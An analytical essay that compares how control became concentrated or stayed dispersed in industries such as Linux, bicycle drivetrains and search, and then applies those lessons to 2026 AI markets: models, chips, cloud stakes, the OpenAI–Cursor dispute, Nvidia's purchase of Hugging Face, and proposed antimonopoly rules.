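Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, published the first version of Linux in 1991. Linux is a kernel, the core of an operating system, and anyone may copy or fork it. A company that distributes a modified version, even for a fee, must offer the modified code on the same terms, so it can't keep its improvements to itself.

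Hundreds of companies contribute to Linux, and in most releases the largest contributor supplies not much more than a tenth of the changes. If Intel stopped contributing, the others could carry on. Chromium is open source too, but Google makes nearly all the changes to it, so the license alone doesn't explain why control of Linux stayed dispersed. Copyright ownership also matters. MongoDB could put its database under a new license because it held the rights to it, but nobody can do that with Linux, because thousands of people and companies own the copyright in different pieces of the code.

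Torvalds and the developers who work with him decide what enters the official version of the Linux kernel. In October 2024, because of sanctions, they removed about a dozen Russians from the list of maintainers, the people responsible for particular parts of the kernel. The Russians still had the right to copy the code and develop their own version, but few users would have switched to it.

Companies have also gained control of products built on Linux. Red Hat, which IBM bought in 2019, sells a leading version of Linux for businesses. In 2023 it stopped publishing that version's exact source code, and Oracle, SUSE and a smaller company formed a group to publish compatible code. Android uses the Linux kernel, but Google controls Android largely through its apps and contracts. Amazon rents out computers that run Linux. The main duties in the Linux license apply only to companies that distribute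 the software, so Amazon can run a modified kernel on its own machines without publishing the changes.

### How Shimano closed the bicycle drivetrain

In the early 1980s a bicycle maker could buy the six parts of a drivetrain from six companies and expect them to work together. The parts were the shifters, derailleurs (which move the chain from one sprocket to another), freewheel, chain, hubs and brake levers. More than 50 firms supplied them for road bicycles in 1984. Only 5.6 percent of new road models had all six parts from the same firm, according to *The Power of Integrality* (Fixson and Park, 2007).

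Cyclists once had to find the right position for the shift lever by feel. In 1985 the Japanese company Shimano introduced a lever with preset positions, so that each click moved the chain exactly one sprocket. The four parts involved had to match precisely, so Shimano redesigned them together, and they were no longer compatible with other firms' parts.

A company that made only chains could now sell them for fewer bicycles. SunTour and Campagnolo, which also sold whole sets, had their own click systems by 1987 but needed years to match Shimano's performance. By 1990, 94 percent of new road and mountain models had all six parts from one firm. Shimano had held 12 to 20 percent of the road market for each part in the early 1980s. It now supplied 57 percent of road models and 78 percent of mountain models. These are shares of models on sale in the United States, not of bicycles sold. Campagnolo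 still had 28 percent of road models, so "near-monopoly" describes the mountain bicycle market better.

Shimano had already tried incompatible parts in the early 1980s, when it sold sets with better aerodynamics, but most customers saw no benefit and dealers resented having to buy special tools to repair them. In 1985 it gave dealers the new tools free and sent technicians to train them. Making the parts incompatible was evidently not enough, since customers also had to want the improvement that the redesign made possible.

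Fixson and Park found no clear difference in the three large firms' advertising, and all three sold sets across the price range. Their comparison doesn't cover discounts for buying a whole set, which might have had the same effect as the engineering. SRAM, then a small American maker of twist shifters, sued Shimano in 1990. Lewis Rice, SRAM's law firm, alleges in *A trusted partnership from start-up to world-renowned bicycle component manufacturer* that Shimano refused to sell derailleurs to customers that didn't also buy its shifters. SRAM also objected to what it called an effective 10 percent discount on all-Shimano drivetrains.

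Suppose a Shimano set has a list price of $100, including $15 for the shifters, but Shimano charges a bicycle maker $90 for the whole set and $85 for the set without shifters. SRAM would have to sell its shifters for less than $5 to win the order, even if Shimano spends $12 making its own.

Shimano and SRAM settled in 1991. A jury later found that Shimano had broken the terms of the settlement and awarded $2.9 million over below-cost pricing (Los Angeles Times, 1999). Shimano called the verdict erroneous.

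Shimano kept its lead, and in 1996 its parts were on 79 percent of new American models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Shimano And The High-End Road Bike Industry*. SRAM became a serious competitor, but it did so by selling complete drivetrains itself. Tour Magazin's *Who rides what* reports that ten of the top men's professional teams used Shimano in 2026, four fewer than the year before, and BikeRadar's *Scott, Ridley and Orbea are back, but still no Factor* counts seven of the 18 teams on SRAM. Sponsorship is a poor measure of sales, but bicycle makers do have a second supplier of complete drivetrains.

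Some specialists survive, such as KMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chains for both Shimano and SRAM drivetrains. In December 2026 Shimano raised its stake in KMC from 1.35 percent to around 6 percent (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Shimano increases stake in KMC*, 2026), which is still far too little to control the company.

### Nine industries and seven conditions

The table compares the five main cases and drivetrains with the three industries whose interfaces stayed open. Entries for the first six describe the years in which control became concentrated, and all entries in the table are rough judgments. "Adjacent layers" means that at least one large firm supplied two or more layers. The last column shows how far the law or a license restrained such a firm.

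| Industry | Scale economies in a required part | Owner of the interface | Network effects | Switching costs | Multihoming | Adjacent layers | Legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Strong | Each local utility | Weak | High | Hard | Yes | Weak |
| Telephony | Moderate | Bell, for its own network | Strong | Moderate | Costly | Yes | Weak |
| PC operating systems | Strong | Microsoft | Strong | High | Hard | Yes | Weak |
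| Cloud computing | Strong | Each provider, in part | Weak | High | Costly | Yes | Weak |
| Web search and advertising | Strong | Nobody for pages, Google for much advertising | Strong | Low | Easy for searchers | Yes | Weak |
| Bicycle drivetrains | Modest | Shimano | Weak | Moderate | Only across models | Yes | Weak |
| Stereo components | Weak | Nobody | Moderate | Low | Easy | Yes | Weak |
| Shipping containers | Strong | Nobody | Strong | Low | Easy | Yes | Weak |
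| Linux | Strong | Nobody | Strong | Moderate | Easy | Yes | Strong |

Interface ownership best separates the two groups. In each of the first six industries, a firm owned at least part of an interface that others needed, and in the last three nobody did.

This result is partly circular, because the power to set interfaces is part of what "concentrated control" means. It is informative only if a firm owned the interface before becoming dominant. Microsoft did, since it owned MS-DOS when the PC was new. So did Shimano, whose click system was on only 3 percent of new road models in 1985. Google is a weaker example, because it already led in search when it bought its ad server in 2008.

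Multihoming and switching costs also separate the groups fairly well. Customers could easily use several suppliers of stereo components or shipping, but few households had two electric companies. Search fits badly, because it became concentrated even though anyone can try another search engine in seconds. The experiment that paid people to use Bing suggests that defaults and lack of experience with rivals explain some of this. Bicycle drivetrains are also hard to place, because a bicycle maker could use Shimano on one model and SunTour on another, but after 1985 could not usefully mix their main parts on one bicycle.

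### Conditions that don't separate the groups

Scale economies do not separate the industries that stayed dispersed from those that became concentrated. A container ship and an operating-system kernel are both very expensive, while Shimano took over an industry in which small specialists had been doing well. Scale still affects how many firms survive in a layer. In Langlois and Robertson's account, American carmakers began agreeing on standard parts in 1910 and cut the types of steel tubing from more than 1,600 to 210. Small firms supported standardization most because it let them switch suppliers easily. Most of them disappeared anyway, since assembling cars was much cheaper on a large scale. By contrast, final assembly of a PC added only about $10 to its cost in 1986, so hundreds of firms could do it.

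Network effects are strong in both groups, so their strength matters less than whether they belong to one firm's product or to an open standard. Every port that installs container cranes makes containers more useful to everyone who ships them. When software companies wrote programs for Windows, Microsoft got much of the benefit.

A firm's presence in adjacent layers doesn't distinguish the groups either, because every row has a "yes". RCA made both records and players and still failed to close the system. Shimano's history is better evidence that breadth can help. Shimano could redesign four parts together because it already made all of them, and the rivals that survived also made all four.

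The table also provides little evidence about legal limits, since only Linux has strong ones, and they come from a copyright license its developers chose. Studies of number portability and the AT&T breakup provide much better evidence about what the law can do.

### How other codings would change the result

Two of the entries are especially open to dispute. Container shipping would count as concentrated if judged mainly by who owns the ships. Google came to dominate search while the web's three original standards stayed open, so the interface in that case could be classed as open. With both changes, seven of the nine industries are concentrated, and two of those seven had open interfaces. Only stereo components and Linux remain dispersed, so an open interface no longer looks like much protection against concentration by itself.

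An industry's classification also depends on which layer is examined. The Linux row would belong in the concentrated group if it described Android phones, and the PC row would belong in the dispersed group if it described computer makers instead of operating systems.

Nine industries are too few to test seven conditions, which have 128 possible combinations even if each is simply present or absent. People who already know that an industry is concentrated can also easily find an owned interface in it, so a fairer test would have people rate each industry without knowing how it turned out. Fixson and Park's *A test of Schilling's interfirm product modularity model* applied an existing general theory to drivetrains. The theory explained why the parts became less modular, but only partly explained why the change began or how it ended.

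The comparison cases are hand-picked too. All three had open interfaces for most of their history, so they can't show whether an industry can stay dispersed when somebody owns the interface. The compact disc comes closest to testing this. Philips and Sony owned the main patents and collected royalties on players and discs from 1982, which gave them some power over the rest of the industry. But they licensed the format widely, many companies made players, and the format was still in use after the patents expired.

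## AI services in 2026 compared with the earlier cases

Drexler's picture of many separate AI services has partly come true. A company can buy one product to check contracts, another to write code and a third to answer its customers. But many of these products rely on the same few general models.

### One model behind many services

AI services are built on shared general models mostly because of cost. Suppose training a model from scratch for one task costs $100 million. A thousand such services would cost $100 billion. If one company instead trains a general model for $10 billion, and others can adapt it to each task for $1 million, the same thousand services cost $11 billion. Hardly anyone would choose the first method, so the owner of the general model supplies a part that all thousand services need. A flaw in that model can also appear in all of them at once.

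Drexler's defenders reply that he never limited a service to knowledge of one subject. He argued in his report that a system with broad knowledge can safely do a narrow task. A general model that translates one contract, keeps no memory of it and has no authority to do anything else is still a service in his sense. Specialized models may also survive because they are cheaper to run, since translation doesn't need a model that could manage a company. This is a reasonable defence of Drexler's views on safety, but it leaves open how many firms will own the general models.

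*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to rely less on those firms. "Judge" systems would rate thousands of existing models on qualities such as accuracy, and a "router" would send each question to the most suitable model. A small company with an excellent tax-law model could then receive tax questions without having to attract users to its website.

The router could also become a bottleneck. It would determine which models get customers, much as Google's ranking determines which websites get visitors, and its owner might charge for placement or favor its own models. Quirke and colleagues want the judges to be independent, which would help if someone could enforce that independence. Several of these researchers work at Martian, a company in this field.

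### What it costs to stay in front

Training a leading model is clearly an endogenous sunk cost, since a developer can't recover the money if the model disappoints. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, developing a cutting-edge model now costs billions of dollars. Only five companies have been able to spend that much, and three of them are doing so without success. That leaves two successful firms, about as many as Sutton's model allows, though this may be a coincidence.

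Spending on data centres fits the theory less well. A training run costs the same whether a million or a billion people use the model, but a company needs more machines to answer more questions. It can also rent those machines to someone else. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the competing Grok models, so it can earn money from its computers even when customers prefer Anthropic's models.

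### Shares at each layer

Akimitsu used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure concentration in the layers beneath AI services, using figures available in July 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration.

| Layer | Largest supplier's share | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage on OpenRouter | 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 |
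| Cloud infrastructure | 29% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators | About 86% | At least 7,396 | At most 1.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print leading-edge chips | 100% | About 10,000 | 1 |

Nvidia holds the 86 percent share of accelerators, the chips that do most AI computing. The index for accelerators is the square of Nvidia's share alone.

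The figure for models is the least reliable. OpenRouter lets developers reach many companies' models through one account, so its customers have chosen to use several suppliers. People who only use ChatGPT don't appear in its data. The figure also measures usage, not revenue. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models had about 66 percent of OpenRouter's usage and American developers had 33 percent. If the American models cost ten times as much per unit of text, they would bring in about 83 percent of the revenue.

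Many customers on OpenRouter will accept a cheaper model, which weakens Sutton's reason to expect only a few suppliers. A company that sorts customer complaints may not care which model is best at mathematics, so the market could support many suppliers for that kind of work and only two or three for the hardest tasks.

Frontier models are much more concentrated by country than by firm. Of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample from 2025, Chinese organizations released 79 and American ones 68. The index for developers was about 490 that year, while the index for countries rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first part of 2026.

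Akimitsu also explains when a supplier's power shows up in prices. If accelerators make up 40 percent of the cost of running a service, a 25 percent rise in their price makes the service 10 percent more expensive. Gallium, a metal used in chips, is such a small share of the cost that even a tenfold price rise would barely matter. But a chipmaker can't make those chips without it, and China produces about 99 percent of the low-purity metal. Nvidia could therefore affect AI companies by raising prices or restricting supply, while control of gallium matters almost entirely because supply can be restricted.

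### Cloud companies as owners and landlords

Cloud companies also own parts of the leading model developers. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after its reorganization in October 2025. By then Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic. The developers spend much of the money on computing, so some of it returns to the investors. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that several models on sale may still depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distributor.

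These arrangements look more like the personal computer industry when IBM, Intel and Microsoft needed one another than like the Bell System. OpenAI needs computing, its suppliers need customers, and nearly everyone needs Nvidia's chips. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, which all develop competing models, but having three suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to shut Anthropic down. Google is the partner most likely to manage without the others, because it designs its own AI chips, runs its own cloud, trains its own models and owns Android and Chrome.

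Google's position would become clearer if it stopped selling computing to Anthropic, but it has little reason to stop while it earns money from both those sales and its shares in Anthropic.

### Could users' data create a monopoly?

AI models have weak direct network effects. If a friend uses Claude and you use ChatGPT, you can still send each other the answers. But a developer can learn from its users, so a popular model might improve faster and become even more popular.

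Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, put this feedback into a mathematical model. A developer's stock of useful data, D, changes according to

change in D = ηQ − μD,

where Q is the amount people use its AI model, η is the useful data it gets from each unit of use, and μ is the rate at which data go out of date. They conclude that several developers can coexist when η/μ is below a threshold, while above it a small lead grows until one firm has the market.

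This is theory, and its baseline value of 1.2 for η/μ is an assumption that puts the market on the stable side of the threshold. The formula for the threshold also has a problem. It says that competition becomes unstable when

(ηQ/μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ.

N is the number of developers, θ measures how strongly customers respond to quality, γ(1 − α) measures how much data improve a model, and δ measures the force that keeps developers close together. With the paper's values (N = 4, θ = 2.5, γ = 1.3 and α = 0.35), the second and third factors multiply to about 1.58, while δ is 0.6. In a steady state, new data replace old data at the same rate, so ηQ equals μD and the first factor is 1. The inequality then holds for any η and μ, which would make even the supposedly stable baseline unstable. The feedback may well be real, but we can't use this formula to judge how close the industry is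 to a monopoly.

Zhang and Zhang also warn companies that build services on somebody else's general model that, as the model improves, it can do more of what made those services special. In their baseline, a service loses 2 percent of its special capability a year, and one that adds almost nothing of its own could lose 10 percent. A service survives only if it adds new capability faster than it loses the old. These rates are assumptions too, but the mechanism resembles Microsoft adding a browser to Windows.

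### The open-weight lag

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind, up from its October 2025 estimate of about three months. Anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model, so a short lag limits what the leading developers can charge. If customers can have a model as good as today's best in four months, free of license fees, most won't pay an enormous premium now.

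The short lag is also evidence against strong data feedback. People who run a downloaded model on their own machines normally send no data back to its developer, yet the developers of open-weight models have kept fairly close to the leaders. They may have done so partly by training their models on the leaders' answers.

Leadership in AI has changed much more often than in operating systems or search. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all held first place in 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Microsoft, by contrast, held more than 90 percent of its market for about a decade. But first place in AI has mostly passed among a few companies that were already large, and competition among them doesn't make it easier for another company to enter.

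An open-weight model can also have weaknesses that published benchmarks don't show, because its developer may tune it to well-known tests. A customer still has to find machines to run it on, and those machines probably contain Nvidia's chips.

### Cheaper capability, but not always a cheaper bill

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen very fast, which the price of Windows never did. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the AI price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task, with a median of 50.

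Customers don't always receive the full benefit, because developers also withdraw old models. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 and several related models would stop working on December 11, 2026. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), requests to them will then produce an error, as will requests to versions that customers have adapted to their own work.

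At the prices TecAdmin lists, a company that sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens (pieces of words) a month and receives 200 million back pays $650. OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, would cost $2,000, while a smaller new model, GPT-6 Luna, would cost $200. Switching to Luna would save the company $450 a month, but if Luna doesn't do the job well enough, the bill would triple because the company can't keep using GPT-5 mini.

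Someone who had downloaded an open-weight model, by contrast, could keep running it for years, at whatever the computers cost.

### Changing suppliers

A program that uses an AI model mostly sends it text and receives text back, so changing suppliers can take little work. Many suppliers also accept requests in OpenAI's format. This makes the basic interface more like the IBM PC's BIOS, which competitors copied, than like Windows with its thousands of functions.

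The remaining differences can cause trouble, even among OpenAI's models. TecAdmin notes that some settings GPT-5 accepted no longer work, and that GPT-6.1 Terra requires a different interface when it uses outside tools. A company also has to check that a new model gives acceptable answers. If an employee needs five minutes to judge each of 400 test cases, the check takes about 33 hours, however similar the interfaces are.

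Two surveys from 2025 suggest that companies use several models more readily than they drop a supplier. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 technology executives and found that 37 percent used five or more models, up from 29 percent the year before. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, found that 11 percent of companies building with AI had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. The British cloud inquiry found that less than 1 percent of customers switched each year, so changing model suppliers looks much easier than changing cloud providers. Neither survey covers ordinary people, who may care more than companies do about whether a chatbot remembers their earlier conversations.

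### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a code editor whose users can choose among several developers' models. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on August 14, 2026, as International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports. The purchase gave Cursor an owner that competed with the developers supplying its models.

Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12, the latest date its contract allowed, and would provide no new models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, according to OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models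 from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that xAI had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's, a practice called distillation.

The threat was less serious than it would have been if Cursor had relied on only one supplier. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5 percent of its users' traffic, and Anthropic promised to keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor. Programmers could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts. But *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that some of Cursor's most convenient features need model access through Cursor itself, which a personal account could not replace.

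The cutoff never happened, because OpenAI extended access on November 12 without setting a new deadline. On December 2 the two companies announced a new agreement. Cursor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build two days earlier, kept OpenAI's existing models and gained the newer ones, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced. Clubic reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX uses the models and their output, but neither company has explained those protections or disclosed the price.

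OpenAI's first decision fits Farrell and Weiser's "potential competition" exception, since SpaceX was a rival. It also fits OpenAI's own explanation, since distillation is both a breach of contract and a way to build a competitor. In June 2025, while OpenAI was reportedly trying to buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic had similarly cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude.

The reversal is harder to interpret. TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX would like OpenAI to rent its data centres, but nobody has confirmed either explanation. Programmers kept their choice of models because two large companies made a private deal. A small start-up in the same position would have had much less to offer OpenAI.

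Cursor has another alternative, but it may lose it for political reasons. It built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, citing CNBC, reports that Cursor told two US House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models. The committees reported that the United States had no open model with the price and performance the market required.

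### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the best-known public library of open-weight models. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, 2026). The largest supplier of AI chips would then own the library where many people find alternatives to the large developers' models.

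Nvidia has a good reason to keep that promise. Every free model gives someone a new use for its chips, so it gains from a large library. That reason would not apply to models and software that make it easier to use other companies' chips. Nvidia could also leave every model available and still give its own chips better support, faster updates or a more prominent place on the site.

A useful test of whether Nvidia favors its own chips would compare how well new models on Hugging Face run on them and on those of AMD or Google, before and after the purchase. Counting the models wouldn't reveal such favoritism. If Nvidia closed the library, others could copy most of the models to another site, but they would have to persuade millions of developers to look there. Nvidia's promise is weaker protection than the Linux license, which no new owner can withdraw.

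### Who controls the connector

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, such as a calendar or a company's sales records. Anthropic published it in November 2024. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had set up as a fund within the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's board controls the foundation's budget and membership, and MCP's maintainers make the technical decisions.

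An open connector saves developers a great deal of work. With 5 models and 200 tools, they might otherwise have to write 1,000 separate connections. If every model and tool follows the same standard, they need only 205, one for each model and tool. A small company that makes one good tool can reach the users of all 5 models, and a customer who changes models can keep the tools.

MCP doesn't require any company to supply its model to anyone else, so it could not have protected Cursor. It also doesn't determine which tool a model will use. A travel assistant might be able to reach six airlines through MCP but always check the same one first. If most people accept the first reasonable fare, the assistant's owner can charge an airline to be checked first, as Apple charges Google to be the default search engine in Safari.

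### Where the older cases mislead

People can copy an open-weight model in hours, which they couldn't do with a power plant or a city's telephone wires, and its developer can't take the copies back. However, the copies quickly become outdated. When Redis restricted its license, a group of engineers could maintain the last free version. But if developers stopped publishing open-weight models, users could keep the last version, and someone would have to pay for a large training run to keep up with the leading models.

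Distillation is another form of copying that the older industries lacked. A competitor can buy the leading model's answers and train its own model on them, which may cost much less than repeating the original research. This weakens the protection a leader gets from heavy spending and gives it a reason to restrict access, as OpenAI did with Cursor.

AI may also make other rivals cheaper to build. In the earlier example, BeOS had too few users to justify adapting a drawing program to it. If AI tools cut the cost of that work by 90%, the program's maker would need only 100,000 BeOS users instead of a million, and BeOS had more than 100,000. Programmers might also use AI to rewrite software that now depends on one cloud company's database.

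AI that speeds up AI research could have the opposite effect. Suppose a leader is four months ahead of its follower and reaches a point where its own systems double its research speed. Over the next four months it makes as much progress as it used to make in eight. The follower makes four months' progress, reaches the same point and also doubles its speed. It is still four months behind, but the gap in capability is now twice as large. Estimates of the lag in months would not show this, or any advantage the leader gained from using unreleased models in its own research.

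### No single winner, and rules for a few

The economist Christian Catalini has argued that AI will not have a single winner. So far, the evidence on models supports him. The leader changes often, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a short time, and companies use several models. Nvidia's share of accelerators, however, is much closer to what one would expect of a single winner. The cloud and mobile telephony also suggest that three firms could still control a great deal, particularly if customers with difficult tasks can't use the cheaper alternatives.

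The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that governments should not wait for the market to settle this. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they examine the industry layer by layer, from chips to applications, and recommend tools that governments have long used for railways, telephones and electricity. These include separating the ownership of different layers, requiring suppliers to treat customers equally, and creating public alternatives.

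The breakup of AT&T gives some support to separating cloud companies from model developers. If cloud companies could not own shares in developers, they would have less reason to favor some developers over others, but developers would have to raise billions of dollars elsewhere, and some might not be able to.

Under a rule of equal treatment, OpenAI would have had to justify its decision in the Cursor dispute to a regulator and not just to SpaceX, though the outcome might have been the same. The regulator might well have accepted xAI's earlier distillation as a good reason to refuse, but probably not SpaceX's ownership of a competing model. It would also have had to decide whether new safeguards could prevent more distillation, which is hard to judge from outside either company.
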